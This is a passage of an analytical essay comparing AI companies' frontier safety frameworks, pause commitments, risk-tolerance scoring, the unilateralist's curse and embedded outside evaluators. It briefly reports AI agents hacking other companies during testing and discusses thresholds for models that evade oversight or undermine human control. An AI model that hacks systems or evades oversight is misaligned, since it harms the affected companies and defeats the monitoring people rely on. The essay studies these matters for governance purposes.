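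Google comes closest to mentioning probability. It sets its threshold for cyberattacks at the point where a model gives attackers enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", but it gives no figure for the probability or the severity.

Anthropic's threshold for AI that automates AI research is the most numerical of the companies' thresholds. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The company also treats the threshold as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. These numbers describe what AI can do and how fast it improves, but readers can't use them to work out the chance of a catastrophe.

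A capability threshold marks the point at which a company should take a danger seriously, but the company still has to decide how much risk to accept once its safeguards are in place. All three documents use general wording for that decision. OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, Google must bring it to "an acceptable level", and Anthropic asks developers for "a strong argument" that a model won't contribute to a catastrophe. The decision therefore depends mostly on how each company interprets its own wording.

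The companies also differ in how clearly they identify who decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide together. The governance section of Google's framework mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews but no person or committee. If a Google model caused a disaster, the public could not learn from the framework who had accepted the risk.

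### What happens when a competitor is less careful

OpenAI's framework says the company may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer".

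Suppose, to use invented figures, that OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of dangerous requests and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 60%. If OpenAI thought that criminals would use the rival's model instead, it could lower its own standard to 61% and still be more protective than its rival. The condition about overall risk might rule out such a large drop, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition.

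Google takes rivals' models into account when it assesses a release. It reasons that if other public models are equally capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". This clause doesn't require Google to announce when it relies on this argument or to stay more careful than its rivals. Google also says that its recommended security levels will work only if the whole industry adopts them.

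Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models past its threshold for automating AI research. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead". The second is when every competitor at or near that level has strong safeguards. Anthropic will then delay until its own are at least as good.

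Neither promise would apply if even one careless competitor were close behind. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other situations too, but it doesn't commit to doing so. If it goes ahead partly because rivals are creating the danger anyway, the decision must be approved by both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders that helps choose the board. The company must also explain publicly how the comparison with its rivals affected its decision. That is more scrutiny of a decision to proceed than OpenAI or Google promises in the same situation.

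These clauses are flawed as limits because they make the protection the public gets from one company depend on how another behaves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that measuring risk against competitors could let standards weaken across the industry. Whether a rival's carelessness can ever justify taking a risk is a separate moral question.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

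Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the idea, describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels".

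Version 3.0 replaced this commitment on 24 February 2026. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from its recommendations for the whole industry, which are much more demanding. For models that automate AI research, Anthropic recommends security good enough to stop the most capable states from stealing them, and controls that even the company's chief executive could not get around. Anthropic says of the industry-wide recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its own plans for models at that level include ambitious security research and comprehensive records of its AI development.

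The rewrite also changed how Anthropic judges risk. Previously, the company asked whether its safeguards had reduced the risk to an acceptable level, regardless of what other developers were doing. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months explaining whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. Anthropic used to recognise a level of risk that Britain's safety regulator would call intolerable, meaning unacceptable whatever the benefits, but it now weighs the benefits even for the worst risks.

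Anthropic's reason for this deserves to be taken seriously. It argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful set the pace, and the company that stopped can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also told Business Insider that competition had increased and effective regulation was lacking, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

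Critics focused on trust. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant conceded that Anthropic was responsible for how easily people had got the impression that it was binding itself to pause. Another replied that Anthropic employees had explicitly said it was doing so in more than a dozen conversations. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, also says the old policy contained a commitment to pause.

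The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments". He gave it some credit for honesty in officially withdrawing its promises rather than quietly breaking them later.

I agree with him about the honesty, but I find Anthropic's explanation incomplete. A promise to pause regardless of what competitors do only matters if they keep going, since Anthropic would lose very little by pausing if they all stopped too. Anthropic had competitors in 2023, so it could have foreseen the problem, and it withdrew the promise because of the situation in which it would have mattered. Anthropic would have been more convincing if it had said that the original commitment was a mistake and explained why employees had been so confident about it.

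A company may still hold back without having promised to. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused some of its training for two weeks, partly because its AI agents had hacked another company. OpenAI's framework doesn't call for a pause after such an incident. But outsiders can't base plans on a pause that depends on what the chief executive thinks at the time.

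### Have the other revisions weakened the limits?

Anthropic had loosened parts of its policy before 2026, sometimes for good reasons. In October 2024 it moved from full tests every three months to every six, because the shorter interval had left teams too little time to improve the tests. At the same time, it decided that a model able to copy itself and survive without human help would no longer automatically need stricter protection. In May 2025 it stopped requiring its main security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders, arguing that the dangers in question didn't depend much on an employee stealing a model.

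The threshold for automating AI research has been especially hard to define, and Anthropic revised it in both April and July 2026. Suppose human researchers begin to run out of easy discoveries, so that they alone would make progress at half the old rate, but AI makes up the difference. AI has then doubled the rate of progress compared with what it would have been without AI, but the overall rate is unchanged. Under the July revision, this does not cross the threshold. Anthropic reasons that a steady trend may simply continue, and it wants to detect AI improving itself faster and faster. The distinction is sensible, but the revision also shows why outsiders worry when a company changes a threshold that its own models are approaching.

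Other changes made the policy stricter. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish their criticisms as long as they don't reveal confidential information.

OpenAI's record is also mixed. In its 2025 rewrite of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI gave AI self-improvement its own category and focused more on models that act against their developers' wishes. But it also removed persuasion as a category, moved nuclear weapons to a list of topics for further research, and set out the conditions for responding to careless rivals. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, calls the new version clearer but says it "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI doesn't say how sure it must be that its safeguards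 work.

There is also some doubt about who carries out OpenAI's framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that in July the company had disbanded the team that assesses catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. A company can leave its framework unchanged while giving fewer people the time or authority to apply it, and outsiders would find that much harder to spot than a change in wording.

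Google's most recent revision mostly tightened its framework. It added lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe, including one for models that might undermine human control and get around basic oversight. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review by frontierrisk, welcomed this but called the new governance section thin and noted that the company still relies on its own judgement.

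### How the frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which SaferAI published in December 2025, is the most detailed attempt to grade these documents. It scores twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and how it organises its decisions. Each entry includes quotations from the framework, the reasoning for the score and a suggested improvement.

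The scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The room for improvement was largest in governance, where the median was 20% and the best existing practices added up to 75%. This is encouraging in one way, because a company doesn't need a scientific breakthrough to appoint a risk officer or let auditors in. Yet seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audits.

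No company scored as high as 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the total risk it is prepared to accept. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. None of the current frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind commits the company to asking the public, who would bear the risk, how much they would accept. The companies may consult outside experts or governments, but mostly about whether a model is dangerous and whether the safeguards work.

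The percentages should not be taken too literally. SaferAI based its criteria on the risk management scheme by Campos and colleagues, and some of the same people worked on both, so a low score partly measures how far a company is from SaferAI's own proposal. The researchers also graded companies' documents rather than their conduct, so a company would score well if it wrote good promises and ignored them, and badly if its staff were careful but its document was vague. The finding about risk tolerance is more reliable than the overall scores because anyone can check whether a document contains a measurable limit.

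Anthropic received its score of 34%, which no company had exceeded, while its policy still contained the promise to pause. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Anthropic among eight companies whose policies include conditions for halting development, but this count doesn't show how much each condition demands. The conditions for delay in Anthropic's current policy cover far fewer situations than the old promise did.

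### The charge that companies judge themselves

In *The Conscience Fallacy*, a November paper from the Georgia Institute of Technology, Singhal (2026) argues that better scores would not solve the underlying problem, which is that the developer chooses which risks to track, sets the thresholds and judges whether its safeguards are sufficient. An international standard defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and what is tolerable depends on society's values. Under the frameworks, the company whose conduct is in question decides what is tolerable.

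Singhal therefore thinks that the frameworks provide security more than safety. In computing, a system is secure if it stays within its owner's rules. A gun in a locked box that only its owner can open is secure in this sense, but whether people are safe from it depends on laws, training and the owner's behaviour. Similarly, a model can stay within every limit its developer has set and still contribute to something dangerous, for instance when a user gives it a harmless-looking task that is one step of a larger attack.

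The "conscience fallacy" of the title is the belief that an AI system is safe because its makers have trained good judgement into the model. Singhal points out that this judgement comes from people, including those who wrote the training data, ranked the model's answers and drafted its principles. When a company says that a model "went rogue", it draws attention away from these people. Singhal wants incident reports to record who made the relevant decisions as well as what the model did.

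The companies can fairly reply that they already consider more than the model itself. Google considers how widely it will release a model and how often people have tried to misuse similar ones. OpenAI monitors accounts and bans users. Singhal agrees that this is a reasonable start and that such safeguards are necessary, but leaves open how well they work in practice. The reply doesn't answer the complaint about who decides, because OpenAI itself defined the Critical threshold, tested Astra against it, chose the safeguards and judged them sufficient.

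Companies don't always judge themselves leniently. OpenAI classified Astra as Critical, to its own considerable disadvantage. But a company that has judged itself strictly once may still be lenient on the next question, and the public has no independent way to tell. In Europe a regulator may now challenge a company's reasoning, but elsewhere outsiders mostly have to rely on what the company publishes.

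I find Singhal's diagnosis more persuasive than some of the remedies. One would require a developer that keeps its methods secret to prove that its model did not cause a reported harm. That is often impossible to prove, so the rule could make a company pay for frauds and cyberattacks it had nothing to do with. But the case for an outside judge doesn't depend on that proposal, and Anthropic makes much the same case. Its policy says the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which of those arguments are adequate.

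### Is a limit that a company can change better than none?

Anthropic and OpenAI both call their frameworks living documents. They argue that nobody in 2023 could have written the right rules for the models of 2026, and that a company bound by outdated rules would waste effort on the wrong dangers. Anthropic also says that public goals have helped it get safety work done, because that work needs cooperation and sometimes sacrifices from teams with more immediate commercial priorities.

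OpenAI's experience with Astra supports this. The definition of a Critical model had been public for more than a year, so the staff didn't have to start by arguing about whether the test results mattered. A company without a framework could also have released Astra without having to explain itself to anyone.

Published limits are also easier to copy. OpenAI acknowledges that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's and that Meta's framework helped shape its criteria for choosing risks. Williams and Freund describe company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European rules. Legislators who knew little about AI could start with something companies had already shown to be workable.

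The companies' frameworks contained thresholds, tests and reports, and the American laws now require companies to publish documents of the same kind. No company had offered a measurable limit on the total risk it would impose, so legislators had none to copy, and the laws don't contain one. If the leading companies had published even rough limits, lawmakers would have found it harder to dismiss the idea as impractical.

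The best-known promises may not be the legally enforceable ones. Anthropic says it deals with legal requirements that go beyond its Responsible Scaling Policy, or differ from it, in separate documents. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Using separate documents is legitimate, since a policy for researchers and a document for regulators have different purposes. But a reader who finds a promise in one of the well-known frameworks has to check whether the company has repeated it somewhere that a regulator could hold the company to it.

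## How far can a developer trust its own risk judgement?

A company that applies its own safety framework has to estimate risks that it would profit from finding small, which can bias its estimates. It can also make honest mistakes. These mistakes matter more when several developers can each act alone, because the one with the lowest estimate of the risk is the most likely to go ahead.

### Conflict of interest

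A conflict of interest arises when someone who judges a matter on behalf of others has a personal stake in the answer, even if they are honest. A researcher who owns shares in an AI company may sincerely believe that another week of testing would reveal nothing, and may find this easier to believe because the testing would delay Friday's release.

*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) distinguishes two ways self-interest leads to harm. An action may be good for the agent and bad for everyone else, or the agent may have overestimated even its own gain. An AI company could make either mistake. The threat of liability discourages a company that foresees damage to other people, but it does little to deter one that has persuaded itself there will be none.

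Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, said of AI companies in September 2026 that "we can't trust them completely to tell us about the safety of models" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). He thought the tests that companies publish before a release might not reflect how they had used the model. Companies often run new models internally with safeguards switched off, and Anthropic's models hacked three companies during tests while running without the monitoring it uses on public versions. The lack of monitoring may have been an oversight that had nothing to do with money, but outsiders can't tell, so a conflict of interest matters even when nobody has done anything wrong.

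Scientists who own no company shares can have the same problem. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) describes researchers who had altered flu viruses in ways that could have caused a disaster if the viruses had escaped. When critics challenged them, they relied on internal reviews and on reviewers whose priorities closely matched their own. Armstrong doesn't accuse them of bad faith. Researchers compete for money and prestige, so they naturally defend their own projects.

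An AI company can have reasons to exaggerate danger as well as to play it down. A frightening model also sounds powerful, and Amodei (2026) acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that people have accused Anthropic of hype and regulatory capture. An outsider therefore can't correct for a company's bias simply by assuming the risk is somewhat higher than the company claims.

### The unilateralist's curse

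Even developers who cared only about the public good would make too many bad releases if each acted on its own judgement. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider situations in which any member of a group can take an action that affects everybody. Most members may see that an action is a bad idea, but the larger the group, the more likely someone is to overestimate the action's value and go ahead. Bostrom et al. call this the unilateralist's curse.

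One of their examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people there could have introduced them in the mid-nineteenth century, but hardly anyone did. In 1859 a landowner, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two for hunting, reportedly saying that a few "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

The idea comes from auction theory. If bidders make independent guesses about what an item is worth, the highest guess wins and is probably too high.

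Suppose five developers could each release a similar model, and a single release would cause nearly all of the benefit and harm. The true value of a release, measured as benefits minus harms in arbitrary units, is −1, so nobody should release the model. Each developer's estimate is this value plus a random error. The errors are independent and follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of them fall between −1 and +1.

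A developer wrongly favours release if its error is greater than +1, which happens 16% of the time. The chance that all five avoid this mistake is 0.84 multiplied by itself five times, or 42%. At least one developer therefore releases the model 58% of the time. The general formula is

P = 1 − F(−V)^N

where V is the true value (here negative), N is the number of developers, and F(x) is the chance that a developer's error is less than x.

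The problem arises because the highest estimate decides what happens, not because any of the five developers is biased, greedy or careless. In this example the highest of the five estimates averages about +0.2, so the most optimistic developer typically judges the release slightly beneficial when the model is in fact harmful.

The developers can reduce the danger by demanding an estimate above some bar T, instead of above zero. Each one then wrongly releases the model only if its error is greater than T + 1. To bring the group's error rate back to the 16% of a single developer, they need F(T + 1)^5 = 0.84. This makes F(T + 1) about 0.966 and T + 1 about 1.83, so T is about 0.8. The bar rises with the number of developers:

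| Developers who can act alone | Chance that at least one wrongly releases | Estimate each must demand to bring this back to 16% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0 |
| 2 | 29% | 0.4 |
| 5 | 58% | 0.8 |
| 10 | 82% | 1.1 |
| 20 | 97% | 1.4 |

The higher bar rarely keeps a clearly good model from being released. If a model's true value is +1, the chance that all five developers withhold it is 1.5%, up from about 0.01%. For a model worth only +0.3, the chance is 17%, up from under 1%, so the public would lose more of the modest improvements.

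A single overly optimistic developer does the most damage when nobody can undo its release, as with published weights or a new method of attack. Bostrom and colleagues think the unilateralist's curse is milder for reversible actions but doesn't disappear, since harm can occur before anyone notices.

### When any one party can block

The same mathematics applies in reverse when an action needs everybody's agreement, because one refusal can block it. In a Norse myth that Bostrom and colleagues retell, the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him, but one giantess refuses and he stays dead. Similarly, any one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto most resolutions.

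Suppose a project is worth +1 and five parties must all approve it. If each independently makes the mistake of objecting 16% of the time, the group blocks the good project 58% of the time. To lower the group's rate to 16%, each party should object only if its estimate of the project's value is below about −0.8.

This is a reason not to give a veto to every safety reviewer at an AI company. In this example, five independent vetoes would stop almost every bad release but also more than half of the good ones. An agreement among developers to slow down has the opposite weakness, because one company that thinks the slowdown is a mistake can ruin it by carrying on.

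### Pooling evidence, raising the bar and deferring to the group

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which says that people who could act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, by just enough to remove the group's bias. They suggest three ways to do this.

The developers can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone decides. If the five in the example averaged their estimates, they would wrongly favour the harmful release only about 1% of the time. But companies guard their secrets, and sharing may itself be dangerous. For example, it would have been risky for Anthropic to send its new attack on encryption to every rival for comment. People may also still disagree when they all have the same facts.

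A developer that can't consult the others can require a higher estimated value before release. It imagines that its estimate is the highest and that everyone else has decided against release, then asks whether it still thinks release is wise. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that the threshold with the best average result is 0.54 for two developers and 1 for four, if projects are good as often as bad and vary in value about as much as the estimates err. They concede that few people could do this calculation for a real decision, where value is rarely a single number and the number of others who could act may be unknown.

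Developers can also keep their own opinions but let the group decide, a policy that Bostrom and colleagues summarise as "comply in action, defy in thought". The group could decide by majority vote or by the rules of an existing institution. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, because that person is no more likely than anyone else to be an optimist.

The table compares these methods for the five developers:

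| How the group decides | Harmful project (−1) goes ahead | Good project (+1) does not |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can go ahead if their estimate is above 0 | 58% | 0.01% |
| Anyone can go ahead if their estimate is above about 0.8 | 16% | 1.5% |
| Anyone can block | 0.01% | 58% |
| One arbitrary member decides | 16% | 16% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% |
| Average of all five estimates | 1% | 1% |

Voting and averaging do best, but both require deciding who belongs to the group. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to act can be skewed, because people who thought the project was a bad idea may never have acquired the means to carry it out. This applies strongly to frontier AI, since someone who believed in 2015 that nobody should build such systems probably didn't found a company to build them. A vote among today's leading developers would therefore leave out many of the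 people most worried about the risks, as well as nearly everyone who would have to live with the result.

Deferring to existing institutions is the easiest method when they have an answer, but American law sets no risk limit for AI. National rules also leave a version of the same problem, because the country most optimistic about a technology is the most likely to permit it, just as the most optimistic developer is the most likely to build it.

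### Has acting alone done more good than harm?

Armstrong accepts the mathematics but thinks society often already copes with the curse. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, even though other chemists might have rejected it, because later trials are meant to catch such problems. Most entrepreneurs who ignore common opinion fail, but the public benefits from letting them try.

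These protections work when someone can catch a mistake before it does much damage. Armstrong says they are weak for very rare disasters, poorly regulated activities, and new technologies. He wrote in 2016 that future AI would combine all three, so his reply narrows the argument but does not exempt frontier AI. He also thought a large technology company should worry more than a small one, because it can give a popular but harmful product to many people before regulators respond.

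*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a post on LessWrong, goes further and argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, including loyalty to friends and the threat of prison, and that another rule against acting alone would slow progress. Its examples of people who did good by defying those around them include Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands.

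One commenter on the post replied that the unilateralist's curse assumes everyone wants the common good and disagrees only about how to achieve it. That assumption doesn't fit Tubman's rescues, because slaveholders weren't honestly mistaken about their value. Semmelweis is a better example for the critics, because other doctors did want their patients to live. Cases like his show that a general duty to conform would be harmful, but they don't show that one optimistic company can safely decide for everyone to release something dangerous.

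Bostrom and colleagues concede much of the historical point, writing that it is "not at all clear" that the world would be better off if people had always followed their principle. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote on the leak among the officials with access to the papers. In the 2013 version, they admit that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and they call this embarrassing for their argument.

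"The Unilateralist's Curse" offers two explanations for why unilateral action seems to have served humanity well in the past. People may have been so deferential that the curse, which makes unilateral action too likely, helped to balance the opposite error. Or humanity may have been lucky. Science could have been one very large gamble that paid off many times, which wouldn't show that the gamble was wise. If it was luck, developers should adopt the principle of conformity now. If excessive deference is still common, removing the curse alone could make matters worse.

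The pressure on AI companies not to go ahead seems too weak to offset the unilateralist's curse. Customers and investors reward a successful release, and rivals are trying to release first. An employee who wants to criticise the company publicly faces much stronger pressure to conform, so correcting for the curse would be less appropriate in that case.

### When developers make the same mistakes

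The calculations so far assume that each developer's errors are independent. But AI companies hire from one another, read the same research and use similar tests, so if one overlooks a danger, the others may too.

This changes both the problem and the best remedy. Suppose the five developers have errors of the same size as before, but part of each error comes from a source they share:

| Correlation between any two errors | At least one wrongly favours the harmful release | Their average wrongly favours it |
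|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 10% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% |

As the developers' errors become more alike, the curse weakens, because it is less likely that at least one developer will be wildly optimistic. But consulting the others also helps less. At a correlation of 1, all five developers have the same estimate, so a developer learns nothing by asking its four rivals.

Shared incentives are worse because they push every estimate in the same direction. Suppose each developer overrates every release by 0.5 in addition to its independent random error. The chance that at least one favours releasing the harmful model rises from 58% to 84%, and the chance that their average estimate favours release rises from 1% to 13%. If they all overrated it by 1.5, the average would usually favour release, and adding more equally biased developers would make that mistake more likely.

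Agreement among the leading AI companies is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* gives the example of a population in which 90% of people take their opinions from one guru. Their agreement may carry less information than agreement among a few people who reached their view separately. The commenter advises people to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally". For an AI company, this would mean seeking out critics with different methods and incentives before deciding on a release, especially critics who don't need it to happen.

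### Could an atomic bomb ignite the atmosphere?

The Manhattan Project's scientists had to judge a risk to the whole world in secret. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb would heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. The energy released might make more nitrogen fuse, until the reaction had spread through the entire atmosphere.

Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, travelled to Michigan to discuss whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere with Arthur Compton, who ran the Manhattan Project's plutonium research. According to Physics Today, Compton recalled in his memoir that they wanted more experiments to confirm that it couldn't happen. The physicist Hans Bethe estimated that the first bomb's temperature and pressure would both be too low, but nobody had measured how readily the relevant nuclei fuse.

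According to Nautilus, Bethe said in 1982 that he "didn't believe it from the first minute" and had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations. He told the writer John Horgan that the danger never occurred to him on the day of the first test, in July 1945. He was worried that the part he had helped design to start the reaction wouldn't work.

Teller and two colleagues wrote the formal report only in 1946, the year after the test. They compared the energy that fusion would add to the hot air with the energy that would escape as radiation. The losses always exceeded the gains, even under generous assumptions about how easily nitrogen fuses. The margin shrank as the temperature rose, but the losses were still about 1.6 times the gains at its smallest, which occurred at temperatures far beyond the reach of any bomb then planned. Compton scattering, in which electrons pass energy to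 light, would provide a further margin.

The novelist Pearl Buck made a numerical risk limit public in 1959, when she described an interview with Compton in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. According to her account, quoted in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton would not have proceeded if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than "approximately three in one million". The calculated chance was supposedly slightly lower, so the project continued.

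There are good reasons to doubt this story. Buck published it 14 years after the test, and Nautilus questions the reliability of *The American Weekly*. Later writers also disagree about what she reported. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the calculated odds as slightly less than one in three million, about a ninth of three in one million. His later version, *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, says only that Compton "allegedly" told her this.

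The number also doesn't match the physicists' calculation, which compared energy gained with energy lost and so produced a ratio, not a probability. If their physics was right, the atmosphere could not ignite. The remaining risk was that they had made a mistake, which the calculation could not measure.

As an invented example, if one such calculation in 1,000 contained a serious error, and such an error left a 1-in-100 chance of disaster, the total risk would be one in 100,000, or ten in a million. That is more than three times Compton's reported limit. Experts of this quality did make serious errors. In 1954, designers at Los Alamos expected a hydrogen bomb to explode with the force of about 6 million tons of TNT, but it reached 15 million because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium.

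The physicists were right that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, and AI developers should copy some of what they did. They took a frightening possibility seriously, and a sceptical colleague checked the assumptions. But everyone who checked the calculation belonged to the same wartime project, which tested the bomb before anyone had written the formal report. The government kept that report secret until 1973. If Compton really did set a limit of a three-in-a-million chance, he accepted up to about 7,000 expected deaths, given the world's population at the time, without the knowledge of the people at risk.

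AI companies have more opportunity than Bethe did to let outsiders check their work. They also have more need to, because no theory of AI is as well established as the physics he relied on.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside testers usually saw an AI model shortly before its public release. Testing at that stage can miss dangers that arise during training or internal use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of the OpenAI agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, argues that no test of a finished model could have caught the problem, because it began much earlier.

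In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic chose the non-profit METR and announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR's access had begun. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. A Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), describes METR's terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk team. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes,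 but it can remove information in categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of how it builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified.

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely publish their broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence they found most informative. The company said this evidence could help other AI developers move faster. This is a reasonable safety concern, but a company protecting its profits would give the same reason. In a review the previous March, METR (2026) had found only five removals, and thought that publishing the material would have had some downside for Anthropic and done little to improve the public's understanding of the risk.

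METR has disagreed with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that one of the company's reports did not adequately support its conclusion that a risk was very low, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the report. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that automates research.

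In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) thinks METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, its employees have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can end its access. METR itself discloses the social ties and says that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff. It also says that AI companies have given it access to their models and free use of them. These are real conflicts of interest, though METR's published disagreements are some evidence that they haven't silenced it. The comparison with banks is weaker than Amodei suggests, because a bank can't end its regulator's access.

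OpenAI's programme is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations. METR will look for bad behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success. The other three work as follows:

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it can see | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and approved staff | Apollo writes two reports; OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information |
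| Transluce | A handful of models, including their written reasoning, and selected safety tests | Transluce writes the report; OpenAI can ask for removals, and Transluce can't publish results about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models | Goodfire will publish findings, but it works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for a team of six from Apollo to spend four months at OpenAI testing specific claims, such as that OpenAI's training doesn't reward models for undermining human control. Apollo can publish important information it hears from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can't demand that a finding be removed merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any removal affects its conclusions.

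Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project beginning in early December. Transluce is taking no payment, but OpenAI approved which Transluce staff could take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It may not publish results about internal models, which is a serious limit because the public knows least about those models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings.

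Critics told NPR, in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that the programme was far less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. Such conversations matter because staff can tell an evaluator what it has failed to look for. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz says in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the programme is worth having but falls short of Altman's pledge. That seems fair, especially as OpenAI let the evaluators in voluntarily.

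METR's work at both OpenAI and Anthropic could partly make up for the rivals' reluctance to share evidence with each other. An evaluator that has seen a problem at one company will know to look for it at the other, even if confidentiality prevents it from explaining why. But if both companies rely on METR, they may both miss problems that METR's methods don't detect. Using several evaluators with different methods, as OpenAI does, reduces that risk.

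Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions. METR can publish its view that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed a threshold, but it can't make Anthropic act on that view.

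## Does it justify going ahead that someone else would build it anyway?

A company may agree with its evaluators that a new AI system would be dangerous and still want to build it, because it expects a less careful rival to build one soon. If it is right, its decision affects who builds the system but not whether the public faces the danger. Politicians have defended arms exports in the same way. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* quotes Tony Blair, then Britain's prime minister, who said in 2002 that if Britain stopped selling arms, the result would be that "someone else supplies the arms that we supply".

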